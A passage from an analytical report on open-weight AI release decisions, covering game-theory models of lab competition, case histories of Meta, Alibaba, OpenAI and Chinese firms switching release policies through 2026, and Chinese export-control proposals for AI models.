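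Firms have said less about liability and misuse. A licence can disclaim responsibility to the people who accept it, but not to the victims of an attack, who never agreed to it. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for safety tests, and Meta mentioned security when it kept Muse Wonder closed, which suggests that M affects their decisions. It probably counts for less than the full harm, because most of the damage from a cyberattack would fall on people outside the firm, and the firm would bear only the resulting lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation. A firm may also reason, as OpenAI did about gpt-oss, that its release adds little to the danger from what is already public.

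### A race between labs

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, reduce the decision to a research race. Each lab i chooses aᵢ = 1 (publish) or aᵢ = 0 (stay closed). Its scientific position is then

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over all other labs j.

Here dᵢ is where the lab would stand by its own efforts. If it publishes, it gains δᵢ from outsiders' bug fixes and improvements, and from a better reputation. Δⱼᵢ is what lab i gains when lab j publishes. A lab cares only about its position relative to its strongest competitor, so its payoff is

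uᵢ = μᵢ − the highest μⱼ among the other labs.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite choices that no lab could improve on by changing its own choice alone. It exists where every lab that publishes gains at least as much from publishing as its release adds to the position of its best rival, and every lab that stays closed would gain no more than that. The best rival may be a different lab in the two cases, because a release can lift one competitor past another. To avoid depending on such details, Mladenovic and colleagues also give a cruder test. Lab i should publish if δᵢ exceeds every Δᵢⱼ, and stay closed if δᵢ is below every one of them. (The paper prints those subscripts the other way round, against its own definition.)

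With only two labs, each lab's best rival is always the other, so lab 1 publishes if its own gain from publishing, δ₁, exceeds lab 2's gain from lab 1's weights, Δ₁₂. Suppose lab 1 is at 10 and lab 2 is at 7, and each would gain 2 by publishing. Lab 2 would gain 3 from lab 1's weights, while lab 1 would gain only 1 from lab 2's, so lab 2 publishes and lab 1 does not.

| | Lab 2 stays closed | Lab 2 publishes |
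|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 stays closed | 10 and 7, lab 1 leads by 3 | 11 and 9, lab 1 leads by 2 |
| Lab 1 publishes | 12 and 10, lab 1 leads by 2 | 13 and 12, lab 1 leads by 1 |

Lab 1, the leader, keeps a larger lead by withholding its weights, while lab 2, the follower, narrows the gap by publishing its own. Each lab's choice is best regardless of what the other does, so the only equilibrium is a closed leader and an open follower.

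In this model, each lab's choice depends on how much the labs can learn from each other. Their starting positions of 10 and 7 cancel out, so they would choose the same way if lab 2 started at 50. Followers publish only if leaders have little to learn from them, an assumption Mladenovic and colleagues consider reasonable. If lab 2 caught up and its weights became worth 3 to lab 1, lab 2 would keep its weights closed too.

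The two labs' positions add up to 20 (11 + 9) in the equilibrium, but would add up to 25 if both labs published. Mladenovic and colleagues' condition for an equilibrium to maximise total progress only repeats the condition for an equilibrium. By their definition, a release adds δᵢ plus everything the other labs gain from it. As long as those gains are positive, the total is highest when everyone publishes.

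The paper argues that when there are many labs, determining whether any equilibrium exists besides the one where all stay closed is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a publishing game. The puzzle asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways. In the game, one group of labs represents the variables, and publishing means "true". Another group represents the conditions, and each lab in it becomes the strongest competitor if its condition fails. An assignment that meets every condition corresponds to a stable set of choices. The NP-hardness matters little in practice, because with about ten developers a computer can instantly check all 1,024 or so combinations of choices, which is far easier than estimating δ and Δ.

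The second version of the game lets a lab publish in part, with aᵢ anywhere between 0 and 1. A classic theorem guarantees that this version has a pure equilibrium, because each lab's payoff is smooth enough and has a single peak or plateau. The equilibrium conditions can be written as a mixed-integer program, which standard software can solve for modest numbers of labs. Each lab opens further as long as the next step helps it more than it helps its best rival.

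With two labs, this still leads to either full release or none, except in a tie. A third lab can make partial release the best choice. For example, a lab might gain 3 from full release, while one rival stands at 10 and would gain 1, and another stands at 8 and would gain 6. Full release would raise the best rival's standing from 10 to 14, and that increase of 4 would outweigh the lab's gain of 3. A 40 percent release would give the lab 1.2 and bring both rivals to 10.4, for a net gain of 0.8. Releasing more would mostly help the second rival, which would then be the stronger of the two. Alibaba's text-only public version of Qwen3.8-Max is a partial release of this kind, though its reasons may have been commercial.

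### A developer, a specialist and a regulator

Mladenovic and colleagues leave out money. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, leave out rival labs and ask how a developer earns from companies that adapt its model. The game has a general developer and a specialist, such as a firm that tunes the model for legal work. They move in this order:

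1. A regulator announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty p for any model below it. The penalty stands for the cost of rules from which open models are exempt, as some are under the EU's AI Act.
2. The developer and the specialist bargain over s, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
3. The developer, whose model has quality α₀, chooses its openness ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public).
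4. The specialist improves the model to quality α₁, which also sets the total revenue.

The developer's payoff is

(εω + s(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, with p charged only if ω < θ.

Openness replaces its share of revenue, s, with a reputational benefit, ε, which is usually smaller. It adds a cost of releasing the model safely, α₀ω, which grows with the model's quality. But it reduces the developer's hosting bill, which depends on the cost rate c. The specialist receives

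(1 − s(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

The middle term is the cost of improving the model, which becomes prohibitive as ω approaches zero. The specialist's best choice is α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − s(1 − ω) − cω)/2, so it barely improves a nearly closed model.

Qiu and colleagues work through an example of a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps the model almost closed and splits the revenue roughly evenly with a specialist. Quality barely rises, and each ends up with about 0.048. If a regulator sets an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to exactly 0.6 and quality rises to 0.27. Both do better, with the developer getting 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

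A penalty for keeping the model closed can make the developer richer because it makes the developer's promise to open the model believable. In the new bargain, the developer gets 97 percent of the closed revenue, which the specialist accepts because it earns so much more from an open model. Without the penalty, the developer could take the 97 percent and then keep the model closed, which would earn it about 0.092 and leave the specialist almost nothing, so the specialist would not agree to the bargain.

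At that split, the developer earns 0.092 − p by staying closed, where p is the penalty, and 0.058 by complying, so it complies only if the penalty exceeds about 0.035. Below that, it keeps the weights closed and pays the penalty. (The paper's general formula for this boundary gives a penalty of nearly 0.2, but it doesn't fit the paper's own example because it treats final quality as the same whether or not the developer opens.) Raising the threshold makes compliance more expensive, so the penalty must also be larger. If both are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

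In general, the better the base model, the more the developer prefers to keep it closed. When the model is ten times as good (α₀ = 1), the developer has plenty to sell without a specialist's help. A rule that the developer obeys can still lead the specialist to improve the model, but it leaves the developer worse off.

### Leaders, followers and firms that catch up

| Firm | Mladenovic and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
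|---|---|---|
| Leader | Stays closed if its best rival would learn more than it gains | Stays closed, because a strong model sells by itself |
| Follower | Publishes if the leader has little to learn from it | Opens in part, so that others improve the model |
| Firm that has caught up | Closes once its weights become useful to the leader | Closes as its model becomes good enough to sell |

The closed flagships of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google fit both models, and so does Alibaba's decision on Qwen4-Max. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, reasoned similarly in March 2024, before his firm published its main models. He said that if he had a leading model, open-sourcing it would "very likely be irrational", but that laggards might do it. Moonshot now leads among open models but still trails the closed ones, so its releases are consistent with his reasoning.

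Z.ai kept its AI models closed when they were weaker and opened them as they improved, the reverse of what both models predict for a firm that is catching up. According to Li, the firm had learned from DeepSeek that publishing was more beneficial than it had thought. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that labs already know what they would gain, and leave uncertain gains to future work. They also assume that the gain doesn't depend on what others do, but Meinhardt and colleagues find that successful open releases put pressure on competitors to publish too.

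The game modeled by Qiu and colleagues has a different weakness. It makes the decision to publish weights depend on an AI model's absolute quality, so developers should have stopped publishing as their models improved. Instead, the best open-weight models of 2026 are far better than the closed models of 2023. The game has no competing developer, but what a firm can charge depends on the alternatives its customers have. One case in the paper's own data also fits poorly, since DeepSeek's open V3 scored 87.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in late 2024, a tenth of a point below the best closed model listed.

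Neither model explains why Alibaba and Moonshot made different choices in November 2026, but the terms of the inequality suggest a plausible reason. Alibaba can serve Qwen4-Max from its own cloud, so it needs no outside chips, and the flagship attracts cloud customers even though its weights aren't public. Its small open models can keep developers using Qwen. Moonshot has no cloud and too few chips, and foreign customers have less reason to trust it, so it would lose more by withholding its weights. This explanation was formed after the fact, and it would be less plausible if Moonshot withheld the weights of its next model while still short of chips.

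Money may matter more than either firm's preferences. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that economics alone decides the supply of open models, and expects Chinese labs to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026. A firm running out of cash needs service revenue this year more than fame that might bring in money later. Moonshot had already moved some way in that direction. Under its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, the largest commercial users only had to display the model's name, but a year later the K3 licence required large hosts to negotiate a contract (Willison, 2026).

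## Firms that changed their release policy

Moonshot tightened its licence but kept publishing its weights. Other developers have changed whether they publish the weights of their strongest models, a switch known as a release reversal. Alibaba reversed its policy twice in 2026. Meta stopped publishing the weights of its new models in April 2026 and resumed in August, but did not release those of its best one.

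### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. When it published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a public letter. He expected AI to develop as operating systems had, with an open system like Linux overtaking closed rivals. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, and he wrote that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models was not its business. Industry analysts cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta wants an open AI world* gave another reason. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could offer AI cheaply on their own cloud services, while Meta had no such service and so gained from a model that other firms' clouds would host.

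In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities made release irresponsible. He repeated this reservation in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on 30 July 2025. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", without saying which abilities would rule a model out.

By then Meta had commercial reasons to reconsider. Critics had panned Llama 4, the open-weight family it released in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise some of the published test scores. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work.

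Wang's group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept it closed. The model ran Meta's assistant, and only selected partners had API access (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). That made it harder to get than the paid models of OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Its shares rose 6 percent that day (Bloomberg, 2026, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*), though investors were probably reacting more to the model's competitiveness than to Meta's decision to keep it closed.

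Meta had declined to release Muse Spark's weights on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). The concern is reasonable because, although the model refused 98 percent of requests for help with biological weapons in one test, users can remove such refusals from an open-weight model. The Next Web (2026) offered a commercial explanation, that a firm trying to catch up does not want to show rivals its new architecture. Meta said it could now match the largest published Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the training computation, so it had something to protect. Weights reveal a model's architecture, though not the data or the training recipe.

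Four months later, on 10 August, Meta changed course again and published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop or a single graphics card. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Meta had made Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. It also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had recently launched as a closed model, "in the coming weeks". DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* had warned developers that they could not host version 1.2 themselves and that habits from the Llama era no longer applied.

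In a 6,500-word essay explaining the change, Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the US government to make it easier for American developers to use data and to distil other models. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta also wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and have a political argument for public support. Meta also had an opening in the market, because few strong Western open-weight models existed and, as Lambert (2026) finds in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Western models win far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and ability.

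Zuckerberg's promise was narrower than the essay's argument. He said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new lab was running, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (2026). Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. That could make the next decision depend less on him, but he controls about 61 percent of Meta's shareholder votes, which limits the board's power over him.

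### What Meta published in the end

Meta published the promised Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October, 66 days after the pledge. By then Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model. Meta had released version 1.3 on 2 September, and *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not decided whether to publish that version's weights. On 12 October Meta introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It offers the first through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code, and the second only to Muse Code subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

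Some observers thought the extra safety training had damaged the open model, because it came out after version 1.3 but scored lower. Lambert thought it was more likely version 1.2 with a one-point loss on the Intelligence Index, and the title of PyTorch's announcement confirms that it was version 1.2. A one-point loss is worth accepting for the safety training if that training still works once users have the weights.

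Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Its release therefore helped people who wanted an American model a great deal, but it did not advance the open frontier. Version 1.3 might have done so. Wang said in September that it was ahead of every current Chinese model, a claim Constantin calls hard to check. If Wang was right, releasing version 1.3 would have made Meta the pivotal developer, but Meta withheld it and published a weaker model.

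The licence is also stricter than Glimmer's. A product built on Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse". A company with total revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on its answers. The licence allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

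Kitson suggests that Meta's decision fits the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. This explanation is stronger for Glimmer than for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption excludes models that pose a systemic risk, and a licence with usage rules may not count as open source. Kitson also notes that Zuckerberg had recently said on a podcast that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous. By then, Meta was also keeping Muse Wonder secret.

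Safety alone can't easily explain Meta's decisions. In October it published a later version of the model it had withheld in April. It may have judged the added danger smaller because Chinese firms had published strong models in the meantime, or it may have trusted its new safety training. Its business had also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta didn't sell access to models, but by October 2026 it did. Publishing version 1.2 while charging for Muse Wonder gave Meta much of the publicity of an open release and left its best product without a free competitor.

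### Alibaba and the Max models

Alibaba's first change is hard to date, but September 2025 is a better date than January. In January, the company introduced its Max line and sold access without publishing the weights, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* recounts. In April, it published the largest model of its new Qwen3 family, so its best current model was open again. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September, and from then until the following August it held back the top model of each generation and published smaller ones.

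In early March 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, left with two colleagues, a day after the team had published a set of small models. According to unverified accounts relayed by VentureBeat (2026), managers told a staff meeting that Lin's team had grown too large to remain self-contained and that Alibaba Cloud's laboratory would manage its parts directly. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, wrote to staff on 5 March that the company was "continuing to uphold our open-source model strategy". VentureBeat still warned that Alibaba might offer future flagship models only through a paid service to please investors, and told readers to download the existing models while they could.

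The warning looked right that spring, when Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and then Qwen3.7-Max closed but published two smaller Qwen3.6 models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. It also began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool. According to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, these changes suggest that Alibaba now wanted revenue from its top models more than reach. Lin's departure can't have started the policy, since Qwen3-Max had been closed for about half a year when he left.

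In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max at a conference in Shanghai, days after Moonshot had made Kimi K3 available. The model went on sale on 2 August, and within a week Alibaba published its weights, which it had not done for any earlier Max model. Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the open-weight lead in Alibaba's absence, and Alibaba most likely changed its policy to compete for that lead again. It probably lost little by releasing the weights, given the model's size and the features missing from the public version.

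Two of Alibaba's release decisions fit the research race described by Mladenovic and colleagues, in which leading firms keep their models closed while those behind publish theirs. Qwen3.7-Max was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the Intelligence Index when it came out, and Alibaba kept it closed. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58, behind Kimi K3's 60. Two models are weak evidence, however, and Alibaba had also kept models closed when it wasn't clearly ahead.

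*Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported in mid-August that users had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million. Alibaba's flagship was closed for most of those six months, so the smaller models must account for nearly all of the total. Alibaba could therefore expect to keep most of this audience without publishing another flagship.

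Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max three months after the August release, so that release did not mark a lasting change in policy. Cloud revenue was a likely reason, and pressure from Beijing may have contributed.

### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI made the first well-known decision of this kind in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a text for several plausible paragraphs, and feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. It therefore published only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Phones can now run more capable models, but this is still one of the few cases in which a developer released a model in stages and watched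 what happened between them.

OpenAI stopped publishing its language models' weights with GPT-3, which it offered only through an API when it launched the service in June 2020. It said that the income would pay for research, that the model was too large for most small organisations to run, and that it could cut off users who abused a hosted service. OpenAI also kept its later flagship models closed, and released no general language model's weights for the next five years.

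DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed OpenAI's policy. Eleven days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the top priority. On 31 March he said OpenAI would release an open-weight model in the coming months. The company delayed it in June and again in July, the second time for the safety tests described earlier. It published gpt-oss on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, in two sizes with about 120 and 20 billion parameters.

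Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model. The timing makes the likely commercial motive fairly clear. Developers who wanted to run a model on their own machines had been turning to Chinese ones, and OpenAI could offer them an alternative without releasing anything that its paying customers would prefer to GPT-5. Since then it has not opened a flagship model, though it has published specialized variants such as gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, which classifies content according to a policy the user writes.

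### Three Chinese firms that opened in 2025

R1 also influenced Chinese developers that had kept their best models closed. In 2024, Z.ai offered its flagship, GLM-4, only as a paid service. It released the weights of mid-size models in April 2025 and of its new flagship, GLM-4.5, that July, the latter under the permissive MIT licence. More than a year later, it was still releasing its flagship's weights, with GLM-5.3. Moonshot also released the weights of its flagship, Kimi K2, in July 2025.

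Baidu changed its policy the most sharply. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that open models would fall further behind closed ones. On 14 February 2025 Baidu announced that it would open its Ernie 4.5 models from 30 June, and Li told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much openness could help adoption. Baidu released ten models on that date, the largest with 424 billion parameters. By then its chatbot was competing with popular free ones, so keeping its models closed protected less than it once had. In November 2025 Baidu introduced Ernie 5.0 as a closed model.

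### Removing a skill before publishing

A developer worried about one of a model's abilities can try to weaken that ability before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, and it published the weights on schedule. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for the previous model.

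How much the filter achieved depends on the baseline. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, or 9.5 of 57.5 points. If Moonshot had not published the model, it would have withheld the whole gain from people who wanted to download it, at least until another developer matched it. By the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, the release should be compared with the best open-weight model already public. If that was Moonshot's previous model, the release raised the best open-weight score by 48 points even with the filter.

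The modest effect isn't surprising, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing errors and testing ideas until one works. A developer that wants to sell a good coding model can't remove those abilities. Filtering probably works better against hazards that depend on particular facts, because a model can't easily work out a laboratory protocol that wasn't in its training data.

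Filtering is harder to undo than trained refusals. A user who removes a refusal regains an ability the model still has, but restoring filtered knowledge means collecting the missing material and training the model on it. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of hardware, which would stop most hobbyists but would hardly stop an intelligence service. The filter also makes the model less useful to defenders, who use many of the same skills to find security holes before attackers do.

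Moonshot still accepted a lower score on a skill that some customers pay for, even though it was about to release the model in a crowded market. Meta and OpenAI had instead added safety training or delayed a release. One release can't show whether Moonshot would accept a larger loss.

### The changes side by side

In the table, "split" means a firm publishes some models and keeps its flagship closed. Several of the triggers are inferences from timing and from what else the firm was doing.

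| Firm | Date | Direction | Likely trigger | Notice given | Time until next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb 2019 | Open to staged (GPT-2) | Fear of misuse | None | 9 months |
| OpenAI | Nov 2019 | Staged to open (GPT-2) | Little sign of misuse | Smaller versions first | 7 months |
| OpenAI | June 2020 | Open to closed (GPT-3) | Revenue and control of misuse | None | 5 years |
| OpenAI | Aug 2025 | Closed to split (gpt-oss) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | None known by Dec 2026 |
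| Baidu | June 2025 | Closed to open (Ernie 4.5) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Baidu | Nov 2025 | Open to split (Ernie 5.0) | Unclear | None known | None known by Dec 2026 |
| Moonshot | July 2025 | Closed to open (Kimi K2) | Probably DeepSeek-R1 | None known | None known by Dec 2026 |
| Z.ai | July 2025 | Closed to open (GLM-4.5) | DeepSeek-R1 | Mid-size models 3 months earlier | More than a year |
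| Alibaba | Sept 2025 | Open to split (Qwen3-Max) | Revenue | None known | 10 months |
| Alibaba | Aug 2026 | Split to open (Qwen3.8-Max) | Kimi K3 | Weeks at most | 3 months |
| Alibaba | Nov 2026 | Open to split (Qwen4-Max) | Cloud revenue, perhaps Beijing | None known | None known by Dec 2026 |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | Open to closed (Muse Spark) | Failure of Llama 4, safety | General warning 8 months earlier | 4 months |
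| Meta | Aug 2026 | Closed to split (Muse Glimmer) | Chinese open models | None for Glimmer, 66 days for Muse Spark | None known by Dec 2026 |
| Moonshot | Nov 2026 | No change, filtered training (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Fear of cyberattacks | 12 days | None known by Dec 2026 |

The table lists thirteen policy changes by six firms, plus one release in which the policy stayed the same. It leaves out firms whose policies have not changed, such as Anthropic, which has never published the weights of a Claude model, and DeepSeek, which has published its main models since it began. Including such firms would make release policies look much steadier. The table therefore shows what changes have looked like, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a developer is to change its policy in a given year.

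General pledges were weak evidence of what a firm would release. Wu's assurance in March 2026 was compatible with everything Alibaba did afterwards, because a firm that publishes only small models can still say it has an open-source strategy. Zuckerberg's 2024 letter was a good guide to Meta's interests at the time, but not to what Meta would do once those interests changed. Promises about a named model were more reliable. OpenAI, Baidu, Meta and Moonshot all published what they had said they would, although OpenAI was late and Meta took more than two months after saying "weeks". Even a kept promise can disappoint, because the firm may have moved its best work to another model by the time it publishes the promised one.

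Four of the six firms ended up releasing the weights of some models and withholding others, dividing them by rank more than by any fixed size. Meta's largest open Muse model has 816 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion, so neither firm seems to keep a model closed just because it is large. Meta in effect has three tiers, with a permissive licence for Glimmer, a restrictive one for Muse Spark Open and no weights released for Muse Wonder. Most of the reversals in the table did not affect people who build products on 30-billion-parameter models.

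Several firms reversed their policy changes within months. Alibaba's August opening lasted about three months, Meta's closure four, and Baidu's opening less than five. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two start-ups that depend most on being open, have been steadier, perhaps because neither has another large business to fall back on. Firms also tended to open their weights at around the same time. Four did so between June and August 2025, within about seven months of R1, and Alibaba and Meta both did so within a month of Kimi K3. The number of firms publishing weights at any moment is therefore a poor guide to how many decided to do so independently.

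Firms gave much more notice before they started releasing weights than before they stopped. Releasing weights is good publicity, so a firm has reason to announce it early. Baidu named the date more than four months ahead. To stop, a firm only has to launch its next model without the weights, so users find out on launch day. Meta came closest to giving a warning, but its reservation of July 2025 mentioned neither a model nor a date.

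## How Beijing can permit or stop a release

No published order from the Chinese government explains why Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot or Z.ai changed its release policy. The government could still stop every Chinese lab from releasing weights with a single order. The order could not remove weights that are already public, but it could slow the progress of the best open models.

### Ownership, law and informal pressure

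A lab is state-linked if a government can direct or veto its releases through ownership, law or informal pressure. A lab based in China has to obey Chinese law, but that alone doesn't show that officials choose what it publishes.

A shareholder can influence a firm through votes, a board seat or special rights attached to a small stake. In 2023 a state-backed fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary, and in 2025 investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, put money into Z.ai. Neither stake is evidence that the investors can veto the release of weights. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from two commercial companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Moonshot's ownership may become clearer, since it reportedly plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027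 (荣, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026).

On 8 June 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information. China's foreign ministry called the list discriminatory, and Alibaba sued the department, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin from later that month. The dispute is about Alibaba's relations with the Chinese military, so its outcome wouldn't show who decides whether to release Qwen's weights.

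The law gives officials a clearer veto. China keeps a two-part catalogue of controlled technologies, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). Nobody may export the technologies in the first part, and exporters need permission for those in the second, under procedures set out in other laws. The Commerce Ministry runs a separate licensing list for goods with both civilian and military uses, which it has applied to rare earths. The state planning agency can block foreign takeovers.

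The planning agency used that last power against Manus, a start-up that had built a popular AI agent in China, even though the firm had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and within two weeks several Chinese ministries were investigating. The agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it would stay independent. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July that the case made regulators realise they needed ways to control technology leaving the country.

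These laws cover every company in China, so DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot are all state-linked in the weak sense that officials could stop a release. Informal pressure would be a stronger link, but it leaves less evidence. The best-documented case is a set of meetings that the Commerce Ministry held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Published accounts of those meetings don't name DeepSeek or Moonshot. A lab quietly asked to withhold its weights could also describe doing so as a business decision. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that official pressure kept Qwen4-Max closed, although Alibaba's commercial reasons are enough to explain it.

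### From the ministry meetings to Kimi K3

The talks began in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, and Reuters revealed them in early July. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. They had decided nothing, and outsiders knew of the discussions only through press reports.

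Chinese scholars had already suggested how to decide which models can be released. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. For basic, general-purpose open-source technology, developers would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and fall under export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within a strictly controlled group. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) also describes a stricter proposal from the scholar Huang Li, who wants a "negative list" of models that nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find security holes in software. Read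 literally, the second criterion would rule out almost any strong coding model.

On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China should "encourage open source". Schaefer infers that China will not retreat from openness, because Xi listed it first among his principles. But Xi's next principle was to keep AI secure and controllable, and he called for new laws, monitoring and emergency systems. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) objects to treating the remark about open source as a decision. The phrase dates from a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed, and Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security. Webster concludes that the government had not yet settled how to balance the two.

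Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on its own service the day before the speech and promised to publish the weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it. Officials had eleven days to stop the release, and the Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits, but Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July. Webster has no doubt that the government could have prevented this, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see the release of K3, or of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 before it, as an unacceptable risk.

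The inference is reasonable, but K3 was a fairly mild test. American and British government evaluators had found that recent top Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber abilities. Officials who tolerated K3 might still stop a model that was better at attacking computers.

### The October draft

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the export catalogue, on 16 October. The revision would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) translates the main passages of the announcement, its annex and the ministry's explanation. The table covers the parts that matter most for AI models.

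| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service; high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI for generating and altering malicious code |
| Restricted, so exporters need a licence | Models trained on "important data", whatever their size; the core technology of the largest or most capable models; advanced agents; AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; some AI chip designs; the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |
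| Eligible for easier treatment, such as an automatic licence | New open-source releases; a restricted model that a Chinese company runs on its own cloud abroad; joint research abroad; work on international standards |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open source or academic papers; access through an API, app or website; lightweight versions that run on a user's device |

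"Core data" and "important data" are the two most sensitive classes in Chinese data law, with core data the higher of them.

The size and computing thresholds that news reports mentioned are in the annex itself. It restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
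- it ranks among the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

These conditions cover the models at the open frontier and exclude most others. 荣 counts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed Ernie 5.0 as over the parameter limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is under the limit but in the global top ten. The ministry has not named any models. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter models, which far more people can run, would presumably not be covered unless their training data qualified them.

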